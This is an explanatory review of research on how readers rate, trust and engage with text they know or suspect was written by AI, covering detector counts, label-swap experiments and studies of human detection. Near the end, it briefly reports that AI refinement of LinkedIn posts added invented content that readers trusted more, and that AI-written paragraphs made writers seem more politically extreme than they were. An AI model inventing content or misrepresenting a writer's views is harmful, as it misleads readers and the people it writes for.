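# Do readers penalise text they suspect was written by AI, and does disclosure change engagement?

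## What would count as a penalty, and how can it be measured?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have begun to write with large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. LinkedIn posts, news articles, letters of apology and short stories are now written wholly or partly by these programs. Some readers never find out, some guess, and some learn it from a label. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science have studied how readers react, and their findings can look contradictory. In surveys, people complain about AI "slop", meaning careless machine-made content, yet in several blind comparisons they put the machine's text above the human's. Both findings can be true, because a result depends on what readers knew about the text and which reaction the researchers recorded. Much of the apparent conflict comes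 from comparing studies that differ on both.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted text

A text counts as AI-generated when a language model produced most or all of its wording. It counts as AI-assisted when a person wrote or directed it and a model drafted part of it, edited it or rewrote it. Assistance may well be more common. *EditLens* (2025), which introduced a detection model of the same name, cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user had supplied.

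There is no sharp line between human and AI writing. Pangram, a company that makes an AI detector (software that estimates from the text alone how likely or how heavily a writer used AI), had ChatGPT edit one paragraph of literary analysis under different instructions and scored each version from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The version cleaned up for a journal scored 0.52, which the detector classed as lightly edited. Asking for more vibrant language gave 0.79, or moderately edited. Asking for a rewrite in the style of the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro gave 0.89, which the detector classed as "fully AI", although ChatGPT had started from an existing paragraph. Anyone who sorts texts into "AI" and "human" has to choose a cutoff, and two teams with different cutoffs can report different shares of AI text from the same material.

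### How common AI text is

Pangram also offers a browser extension that checks posts as the user scrolls. Between April and June 2026, users who had agreed to share their results supplied 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the average AI rate was 13.8%, and the detector classed 25.72% of posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated. Rates differed greatly between platforms, according to the company's breakdown in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

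| Share of posts classed as fully AI-generated | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The table leaves out AI-assisted posts. PPC Land reports that 23.9% of the long articles on X were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% were mixed or AI-assisted, so counting both groups nearly doubles the figure.

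Pangram sells the detector behind these numbers (the page for its *AI Detector Chrome Extension* lists pricing plans), and it profits if people think AI text is everywhere. The extension's users are also not a random sample. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are a lower bound, because people who install such a tool are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. It is equally plausible that people install it because their feeds are already full of AI text, which would make the figures too high. Spero estimates that the detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. If that is right, false positives account for only about a hundred of the million posts and barely affect the result.

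The other large count of 2026 covers web pages whether or not anyone reads them. For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Many pages in that snapshot are older than ChatGPT, and among those with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so the 35% may not hold for the rest of the recent web. The share also varied by type of site in 2026, from about 10% of .com pages to 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

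Pew Research Center's methodology note says it used an open version of Pangram's detector, so its count is not independent of Pangram's. Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, a cut-off it chose to match Pangram's commercial product. Text that a chatbot had only edited could easily reach that score, so the 10% includes AI-assisted pages as well as AI-generated ones. The open and commercial versions agreed on 96% of a test set of 62,370 pages, but two detectors will agree on most pages with little skill when most pages are human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The open version also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That error rate is tolerable beside 10% but too high for judging the figure for government sites.

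### What the reader knows

A reader of long LinkedIn posts thus has much better grounds for suspicion than a reader of a government website. Suspicion is one of three possible states. When nobody mentions AI, the reader may assume, without thinking about it, that a person wrote the text, or may suspect AI, rightly or wrongly. In the third state, the author, publisher or platform has told the reader that AI was used, which is a disclosure. A short disclosure attached to the content, such as "AI-generated", is an AI label. Undisclosed AI use can leave a reader in either of the first two states.

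In July 2026 LinkedIn announced a button marked "seems like AI slop". *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the button reached that total within two weeks. Each click records a reader's suspicion about a post, but nobody has published how many clicks were on posts that a person had written unaided.

Readers who are told nothing about who wrote a text may not respond like readers who are told that a human wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) showed some readers short fiction with a human label, some with an AI label and some with no label. The researchers had predicted that the unlabelled stories would score between the other two groups, but they scored lowest, averaging 4.37 against 4.52 with the AI label and 4.72 with the human label. None of these differences was statistically reliable, so the experiment does not establish an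 order. But it does not support the assumption that readers take unlabelled text to be human-written, and by 2026 some readers may well begin by doubting that it is.

### Ratings, trust and engagement

A disclosure penalty is a fall in ratings or engagement that results from learning about the AI use while the content stays the same. Readers may give the text a lower mark for quality or accuracy, think less of the person who sent it, or react, comment, share or click less often. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) measured the second of these. In the study, 261 people in Japan rated an author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability on seven-point scales, were told that some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, came from AI, and then rated the author again. Because the text did not change, any change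 in the ratings came from the disclosure or from being asked twice, and the 0% condition helps to separate the two.

Readers can rate a text lower and still be persuaded by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults. Labeling an article about a public policy as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) states its result in its title, and its introduction cites earlier work in which ratings of political content did not necessarily match how much the content changed minds.

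Engagement is even harder to interpret, because it counts favourable and hostile reactions alike. A comment mocking a post for sounding like a chatbot raises the comment count as much as a grateful one does. A post can also get fewer likes because fewer people saw it, even if those who did see it felt no differently about it.

### The label-swap experiment

The cleanest way to isolate the penalty is to show people the same text and randomly vary only whether they are told a human or an AI wrote it. Researchers can also vary whether a human or an AI actually wrote the text, which gives four groups, one for each combination of label and true origin. The following mean ratings, on a 7-point scale, are invented to show the arithmetic.

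| Invented example | Readers hear "a human wrote this" | Readers hear "AI wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| AI text | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Reading across a row changes only the label. For the human text the label costs 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5, and for the AI text 5.9 − 6.4 = −0.5. That is the label effect, and it is the disclosure penalty in its pure form. Reading down a column changes only the text: 6.4 − 6.0 = +0.4 on the left and 5.9 − 5.5 = +0.4 on the right. That is the text effect, and here these readers simply like the AI's prose better. The whole table fits in one line,

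rating = 6.0 + 0.4·T − 0.5·L,

where T is 1 for AI text and 0 for human text, and L is 1 for an AI label and 0 for a human one. (Real data may need a further term, if the label hurts AI text more than human text.)

Now suppose that readers take unmarked text for human work. Without labels, the AI text scores 6.4 and the human text 6.0. With truthful labels, the AI text drops to 5.9 and the human text stays at 6.0. One researcher could report that readers prefer AI writing and another that they prefer human writing, and both could be right about the same texts and readers.

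Suspicion falls between these two cases. If the penalty grows in proportion to how strongly a reader believes that AI wrote the text, L can stand for the strength of that belief, from 0 to 1. Unmarked AI text then keeps its lead in this example unless that belief averages over 0.8 higher for AI texts than for human ones. General distrust lowers both ratings equally, so the ranking could reverse only if readers can tell the two kinds of text apart.

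Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, one trivial anecdote told in ninety-nine styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of thirty of them. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels reversed. The two labelled figures average 54.7%, close to the unlabelled result. The AI text therefore has an edge of about five points over an even split. Labelling it as AI lowers its share by about seven points, enough to cancel that edge, and labelling it as human raises its share by about the same amount.

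Every labelled pair had one AI label and one human label, so we can't tell whether the AI label made one passage less appealing or the human label made the other more appealing. The human label also named Queneau, whose fame may account for some of its effect. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, but they used AI models as the judges.

The text effect also depends on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers clearly favoured AI excerpts for writing quality, while 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human excerpts by odds of nearly eight to one.

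Label-swap experiments are weakened by their reliance on stated answers rather than behaviour. For example, engagement in the Copenhagen Business School research that Sørensen describes includes people's willingness to like or share a post. Participants in an experiment also read the label because there is little else to look at, while people scrolling through a feed may not read it.

### The within-author comparison

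To see how readers actually behave, researchers study posts on real platforms. They give every post an AI score and test whether an author's higher-scoring posts get more or fewer reactions than the same author's other posts. This within-author comparison removes fixed differences between authors. Such differences could distort a comparison across authors, because people who use AI heavily may differ from others in their topics, habits and number of followers.

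In the invented table's terms, this compares unmarked AI text with unmarked human text, so it measures the text effect plus the effect of any suspicion the text arouses. It cannot measure the effect of a label.

Random detector errors mostly blur the comparison and shrink any difference. But if the detector gives high scores to smooth, carefully structured human posts, and such posts are popular, the effect of polish will look like an effect of AI. This is a real risk, because detectors do misclassify human writing. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026), a LinkedIn study of this type, reports that an open Pangram detector classed 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT as "AI-generated". Even a perfect detector wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because authors choose when to use it and may save it for their most important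 announcements.

### The before-and-after study of a labelling rule

A change in a platform's rules can create something close to an experiment. TikTok began asking creators to disclose content that they had wholly generated or significantly edited with AI. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compares how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after disclosure became mandatory, and also reports online experiments. The TikTok comparison covers ordinary users who do not know they are being studied. If engagement with AI content falls when the labels arrive, while engagement with other content holds steady, the label is the likely cause.

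The inference depends on that steadiness. Creators may respond to the rule by making different videos, or by leaving the switch off. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* acknowledges that TikTok had trouble deciding where to draw the line for required disclosure. The ranking algorithm, the software that decides who sees a post, can also affect engagement. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote in August 2026 that views of what the company classed as AI slop had fallen 40% in a few weeks, as Rogelberg reports. A drop like that would reduce total likes on such posts even if every remaining viewer liked them as much as before. Dividing likes by views only partly corrects for this, because an algorithm that shows a post to fewer people usually shows it to different people as well.

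## Do readers rate the same text lower when told that AI wrote it?

A passage lost about seven points when Haverals and Martin put an AI label on it, but the passage it was compared with carried a celebrated author's name. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) removed that advantage in 15 of the 16 experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, where the human label credited the text to "a participant in a prior study". Readers still tended to rate the same text lower when they believed that an AI model had written it.

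### Sixteen experiments on poems and stories

The researchers recruited readers through Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take part in studies, and kept the 27,491 who passed attention checks. They told each reader that the study was about how people evaluate written content. Each reader then read and rated one poem or piece of prose with one label. In the first five experiments, readers rated quality, creativity and enjoyment from 1 to 7. In the others, they mostly rated overall appeal. ChatGPT wrote every text except those in the last experiment.

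Most of the series consists of attempts to remove the penalty. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj told Dolan (2026) that the team had tried at several points to "break" the effect.

| What the researchers varied | Experiments | Readers | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text: first or third person, poetry or prose, emotional tone, human or non-human characters | 5 | 13,099 | No consistent change |
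| The instructions: judge artistry, or judge quality and coherence | 1 | 3,590 | No reliable change |
| The picture of the AI: articles about its abilities, facts about it, a name and gender | 5 | 6,006 | No consistent change |
| The question: mixed feelings as well as appeal | 2 | 1,703 | Appeal fell, mixed feelings did not rise |
| The credit: AI alone, or a person using AI | 3 | 3,093 | Much the same for both |

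Raj and colleagues varied the text to test whether readers would mind AI most where the writing seemed most human. Some results fitted this idea. For example, the AI label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens rather than people. The researchers then repeated the experiment with rewritten stories and added robot characters. This time, using aliens did not reduce the penalty, and stories about animals had a larger penalty than stories about people on creativity and quality, contrary to the idea. With so many combinations tested, a few will look important by chance.

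Humanising the AI also had no reliable effect on the penalty. In one experiment, the penalty grew when the researchers gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. They repeated the experiment twice, the second time with even more human language, and did not find the increase again. Having people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities made no reliable difference either.

Dolan takes the experiment on instructions as a sign that the bias applies both to reading for pleasure and to practical evaluation. That goes too far, because everyone in the experiment read creative prose and only the criteria for judging it changed.

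The penalty did not appear in every experiment. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the project, reported no meaningful effect on short stories. In the published series, an experiment with 2,755 readers of poems and prose found a reliable fall in ratings of enjoyment but not of quality or creativity. The results became more consistent once the researchers used stories from GPT-4, a stronger model. The researchers suggest that better texts, or the fading novelty of ChatGPT, may explain why some early and later results differ. The paper came out in 2026, but its last experiment ran in June 2024, when readers had lived with chatbots for at most a year and a half.

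Raj and colleagues found that telling readers a person had written a story using AI lowered their ratings about as much as telling them AI had written it. The five stories had won the Writer's Digest short-story competition between 2018 and 2022, so people almost certainly wrote them without AI. Each of the 1,572 readers was told that an AI model had written the story, that a participant had written it using an AI model, or that a participant had written it. Compared with the last label, the AI label lowered appeal by 0.393 points and the collaboration label lowered it by 0.390. Weak machine prose cannot explain the drop, because these were prize-winning human stories. The collaboration label did not specify how much the AI had contributed, though, so readers may have assumed it did nearly all the writing. A label such as "AI corrected the spelling" might lower ratings less, but the experiments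 in this series did not test one.

### How big the penalty is

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2% across all the experiments. At that rate, a story rated 5 out of 7 under a human name would get about 4.7 if labelled as AI-written.

The gap can also be compared with how much readers disagree with one another anyway. In the first experiment, on poems, the correlations between label and rating that Raj and colleagues report imply a gap of 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures the typical spread of ratings around their average. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader who saw the human label would have given the poem the higher rating about 54 or 55 times in 100, ignoring ties, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. The label accounts for less than 1% of the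 variation in ratings, and the rest comes from differences between poems and between people.

So the penalty is consistent and small. As in Haverals and Martin's test, it is the gap between text labelled as AI-written and text labelled as human-written, since nobody in the series read an uncredited text. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, studied persuasive copy and concluded that readers reward the human label more than they punish the AI label. If they are right, an AI label lowers ratings by less than 6.2% relative to unlabelled text. Unlabelled stories came last in *Know Your Author*, but its results were too imprecise to settle the question.

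### Authenticity

In half of the experiments Raj and colleagues also asked how authentic the writing seemed, at first with one question and later with a longer scale. They then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical estimate of how much of an association runs through a named intermediate factor. The AI label lowered perceived authenticity, and readers who found a text less authentic rated it lower. Once the analysis held authenticity constant, the label had almost no detectable effect left. (One exception was creativity in the first experiment with alien characters, where the penalty shrank but survived.)

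The analysis doesn't quite show that readers mark the text down because it seems inauthentic, though the researchers favour that explanation. In the first experiment with GPT-4 stories, humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity and effort each accounted for the whole penalty when the researchers entered them separately, and they cannot all be separate causes of the whole penalty. A more ordinary possibility is that readers put off by the label give lower marks on every question that follows, including authenticity. Ruling this out would require an experiment that changes how authentic a text seems while keeping the label the same.

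Two findings do support authenticity as an explanation for the penalty. Perceived threat to the reader's own identity, which the researchers measured alongside authenticity in two experiments, did not explain it, so not every negative reaction can account for the lower ratings. Authenticity still predicted ratings after the researchers controlled for all the other candidate explanations they had measured.

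### When readers like the AI text better

Raj told Dolan that the experiments do not address the quality of AI writing, because the text was the same in every comparison. Judging quality requires comparing human and AI texts, as Sears and Weisberg of Villanova University did in *Bot or not* (2026). The study used six short stories on comparable themes, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each of 1,682 adults read one story with a statement, false for some readers, that a human or an AI had written it.

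ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than human-written ones on quality and 8% higher on how engaging readers found them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'* (2026). Ratings were about 3% higher when readers believed a human was the author. AI stories attributed to a human benefited from both effects and got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

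When stories are correctly labelled, the ChatGPT stories keep roughly half of their lead over the human ones on quality, and more than half on engagement, assuming the label matters equally for both kinds of story. If a human story labelled as AI scores 100 for quality, the same story labelled as human scores about 103, and a ChatGPT story labelled as AI scores about 106. These results don't support the summary people sometimes give, that readers prefer AI writing until they learn who wrote it.

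In other experiments the lead disappeared. For example, *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* (2024) compared two ways of producing AI stories. In one, ChatGPT wrote a story to go with an account the reader had given. In the other, a program picked a suitable story from a collection ChatGPT had written in advance. Readers then reported how much empathy they felt, and some knew who had written each story.

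| How ChatGPT's stories reached the reader | Author shown | Empathy, human stories | Empathy, ChatGPT stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for that reader | No | 3.96 | 4.30 | +0.34 |
| Written for that reader | Yes | 3.93 | 4.02 | +0.09 |
| Picked from a collection | No | 4.01 | 3.83 | −0.18 |
| Picked from a collection | Yes | 4.10 | 3.61 | −0.49 |

Readers rated ChatGPT's custom-written stories higher than the human ones, but its ready-made stories lower. Showing the author lowered the ratings of the ChatGPT stories relative to the human ones by a similar amount in both cases, 0.25 and 0.31 points. For the custom-written stories, this reduced a clear lead to a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

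Labelling a text as AI-written usually lowers its ratings, though the effect is fairly modest. Haoran Chu and a colleague found that an AI label lowered ratings of stories whether a person or ChatGPT had written them (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). Differences between AI and human texts themselves have a much less consistent effect. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 people one unlabelled story each from a pool of 100 human and 100 AI stories, and found that the AI stories drew readers in less but were about equally entertaining. Sears and Weisberg had 1,682 readers but used only six stories, so their study compares those stories precisely but reveals little about others. Results also depend on how the model was trained. The writing experts who rejected AI excerpts in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* were judging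 a model that had only simple instructions. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that they often preferred the AI excerpts once the model had trained on the author's books.

### Research summaries and other informational text

The evidence on whether readers rate summaries lower when told that AI wrote them is mixed, and thinner than the evidence on stories. Readers might care less about who wrote a summary, because a story gains something from having a person behind it.

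A 2024 label-swap experiment, *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, used texts on moral and technological topics. Readers gave the moral texts an average quality score of 4.56 when the stated author was ChatGPT and 4.86 when it was a human. For the technological texts, the scores were 4.77 and 4.94. The scores were about 6% and 3% lower under the ChatGPT label, close to the falls for fiction, and the difference between the topics was not statistically reliable. In the earlier survey experiment, British adults also found a policy article less accurate when it was labelled as AI-written.

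*LLM or Human* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found a different result for research abstracts. It used the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers that predate ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote a new abstract from each full paper and also rewrote the original abstract. The 69 readers all had training in statistics or computer science and had used language models, and most had a doctorate or equivalent. The study told 36 of them truthfully which version they were reading, and the other 33 had to guess.

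The informed group gave higher average ratings than the guessing group to every kind of abstract, on all five measures. If labels simply put readers off, the informed group should have rated the AI versions lower. On a scale from −2 to +2, trust in the human abstracts was 0.38 in the guessing group and 0.78 in the informed group. Trust in abstracts that the model had rewritten was 0.28 and 0.83, respectively. For abstracts that the model had written alone, the two groups were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.54.

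The guessing task may explain much of this. Readers who have to estimate how much AI went into an abstract look for signs of it, and these readers suspected some AI involvement about as strongly in the human abstracts as in the others. They also recognised only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts. A truthful label could then reassure readers that the human abstracts involved no AI and that a researcher had written the originals of the rewritten ones. It would help fully generated abstracts least, and their ratings did gain least on all five measures. Those ratings fell relative to the ratings of human abstracts, which is a weaker version of the pattern in fiction. With 33 and 36 readers in the two groups, though, differences of this size can easily arise by chance, and current models write better than the one in this experiment.

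The clearest contrast with fiction is in how readers judge AI assistance. Raj and colleagues found that a person using AI fared no better than AI alone. But when Akpinar and colleagues showed all three versions of an abstract side by side, correctly labelled, readers strongly preferred the one that a human had written and the model had rewritten. These readers were specialists who used AI tools themselves, and abstracts mainly need to be clear. Both facts probably matter, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

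### Whether the question prompts the answer

A person who reads "ChatGPT wrote this" and is then asked to rate the text's quality may guess that the researchers want an opinion on AI, and give one. If so, the questionnaire itself would cause part of the penalty.

Some features of the design used by Raj and colleagues make it less likely that readers were simply giving the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Each reader saw only one text and one label, so readers could not tell that the label was being tested, and the invitation did not mention AI. Reading an article that praised AI's emotional abilities before a story labelled as AI-written should also have suggested that the researchers wanted kinder ratings, but readers did not give them.

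A subtler version of the objection is that people who disapprove of AI writing can express that disapproval through a low rating, whatever they thought of the text itself, because the rating has no consequences for them. Abel and Johnson tested this by attaching consequences to participants' answers. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it, and falsely told the other half that Brown had. Participants assessed the story and then reported how much money they would give up, and how much work they would do, to read the rest.

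The AI label lowered readers' assessments, as usual, but it did not reliably change how long they read or how much money and work they would give for the ending. Abel and Johnson report the same for the 36% who claimed to value human writing above AI writing. For readers already partway into a story, the label seems to affect their opinion of it more than their behaviour.

The experiment behind the null result may well have missed a small effect of the label on behaviour. By a standard calculation, an experiment with about 327 people in each group would detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the label's effect on the poems' ratings, only about half the time. The behavioural test in Raj and colleagues is weaker evidence still. They let 864 readers give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label made no reliable difference, but the plain AI label had not reliably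 lowered the appeal ratings in that experiment either.

Readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment were deciding whether to finish a story they had begun, and curiosity about an ending does not depend much on who wrote it. Someone who sees the label before the first sentence has much less reason to keep reading.

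## Do readers notice AI text when nobody tells them, and what does suspicion cost?

Most AI text reaches readers without a label, so they have to work out for themselves who wrote it, if they wonder at all. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar tested whether people wonder who wrote the everyday messages they read.

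### Everyday messages

In the first experiment, 647 US adults imagined getting an email from someone called Alex, which was a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. Zhu and Molnar told one group of readers that Alex had written the message word by word, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that either was possible. A fourth group heard nothing about authorship, as in ordinary life. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined these into one score, with 0 as the average impression.

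| What readers heard about the message | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

In Zhu and Molnar's study, readers who were told nothing about how a text was written thought as well of Alex, its supposed writer, as readers who believed Alex had written every word. Readers who learned that Alex had used a chatbot's thank-you note or job application unchanged thought far worse of Alex. The drop from 0.39 to −0.94 is about 1.7 standard deviations, roughly ten times the fall that Raj and colleagues measured when readers judged poems rather than a person.

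The group that heard both possibilities had a score of 0.13, about a fifth of the way from the human score to the AI score, since (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2. If the penalty again grows in proportion to belief in AI authorship, then even readers who were told a chatbot might have written the message responded as if the chance were about one in five.

They did know that other people use these tools. On average they guessed that 42% of Americans had at some point used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else, and that 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. Among the participants themselves, 46% had done so in the previous two weeks, though people who take online studies may use AI more than most. Setionago (2026) similarly reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people expected others to use AI for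 messages more than they would themselves. Readers seem to know that others use AI but not to apply this to the message in front of them.

Zhu and Molnar repeated the test seven months later with 654 new participants, to see whether growing familiarity with AI had made people warier. They used new messages, including a text apologising for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile. The results were the same. Readers who were told nothing about how a message was written assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as someone they knew had written it without AI.

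Personal experience with AI made little difference either. In The Conversation, Molnar writes that people who used generative AI at least every other day penalised a message disclosed as AI-written slightly less than others did. Without disclosure, heavy users, light users and non-users all tended to assume a human author.

The first experiment took place in November 2024, so the second took place around the middle of 2025, and readers may have grown more suspicious since then. The messages were also imaginary, and few people would suspect AI in a note from a friend. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers are much more alert to AI than the public is, and that the next step is to find out what triggers this alertness.

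A newer experiment used posts from LinkedIn, where AI text is much more common. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six posts from before 2020 and had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, refine them under four instructions. The 214 participants, all regular LinkedIn users, each rated one original post and three refined ones, and nobody told them that AI was involved. AI refinement had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent the posts seemed.

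The researchers then asked the participants to judge which posts a human had written without AI. Participants were right 49% of the time and tended to answer "human" when unsure. They may have done slightly better than random guessing, because three in four posts were AI-assisted, and a reader who guessed at random, saying "human" 60% of the time, would be right only 45% of the time.

One instruction was for the model to add an idea that the original post did not contain. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and transparent than the others, even though the model had made up part of the content. Readers also found it easier to tell that AI had altered these posts, so some of the features that reveal AI use may also make a post more convincing.

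### Why people detect AI text poorly

The best-known study of whether people can detect AI text predates ChatGPT. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people in six experiments to judge self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages. In the three main experiments, people correctly identified whether a person or AI had written the text 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Paying them for correct answers did not improve their accuracy, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

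Still, readers agreed in their guesses more than they would have by chance, which means they shared ideas about how machines write. The researchers compared those ideas with what the texts contained.

| Feature of the text | Whom readers suspected | Whom it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A person |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | A person |
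| First-person speech and family topics | A person | Neither |

Other participants had marked which texts were nonsensical or repetitive, without being asked about AI. A simple rule based on their marks correctly classified texts as human or AI 58.8% of the time, so readers lost accuracy by also relying on misleading cues. Software can exploit those cues because they are predictable. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles with the features that readers associate with people, readers judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

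Later models haven't made AI text easier to spot. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts by people and by six AI models, and on average rated both almost equally likely to be machine-written. Small models that anyone can download fooled readers as well as GPT-4o did. Each person made only about two judgments, so the study can't show whether a few participants were good at spotting AI text.

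A few people are very good at recognising AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to read articles, say whether a person or an AI had written each one and explain why. Five often used language models for writing or editing, and the other four did not.

| First set of 60 articles | Four non-users | Five frequent users |
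|---|---|---|
| AI articles correctly identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The frequent users judged 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. They looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Non-users treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and did little better than chance, but they were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

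Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is among frequent users, and the five were not a random sample. After one daily user of language models did almost perfectly, the researchers looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. One of the five still caught none of the articles that a newer model had written under instructions to sound human.

The skilled readers in Russell and colleagues' study are compatible with the unsuspecting heavy users in Zhu and Molnar's because the two studies measured different things. Russell and colleagues paid people to look for AI text and explain each judgement in writing, while Zhu and Molnar tested whether readers would think of AI unprompted. The ability to spot AI text is of little use to readers who never wonder whether they are reading it. Professional editors of AI drafts may also pick up a skill that ordinary chatbot users don't.

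### What unnoticed help does for a writer

A writer whose AI use goes unnoticed can gain from it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their views on three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from a numerical rating of their agreement, a list of their reasons or their own full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, usually making minor changes, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

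Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs and their authors without hearing anything about AI. Each writer supplied both a human and an AI version, so the comparison is within-author.

When writers used AI, readers rated them 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale, 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident. Readers were also more likely to think they were educated, well-paid native speakers of English. People whose own writing seemed unconfident gained most. The changes were about half as large when the model only reworked a writer's full paragraph as when it wrote one almost entirely itself from a numerical rating.

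These impressions also affected how readers behaved. In a later experiment, 802 readers each had 20 pence and could send any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the writer could return some of it, so sending more showed more trust. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. Both gains were largest for paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across.

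AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, which most of them said they would not want. Warning a new group of writers about such effects did not lead them to edit more or to choose their own version more often. So using AI may harm writers even when nobody suspects it, because readers get a slightly wrong impression of them. These findings all concern political opinions, which may be unusually prone to the problem.

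### The Replicant Effect

Readers who think AI may have written a text can trust it less even when a person wrote it. In 2019, Jakesch and other researchers showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts and varied what they believed about who had written them. According to the summary in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), readers trusted the hosts about equally whether they thought AI or people had written all the profiles. When readers believed the profiles were a mixture, they trusted the ones they thought were written by AI less. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

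One explanation is that readers judge by comparison. If every host uses AI, readers learn nothing about a particular host from its use, but among hosts who wrote their own profiles, one who didn't looks careless or evasive. Social media feeds and bookshops now contain this kind of mixture. The readers in Joos and colleagues' experiment also saw a mixture but didn't know it, and their trust did not fall. Trust apparently depends on whether readers believe that the text around them is mixed.

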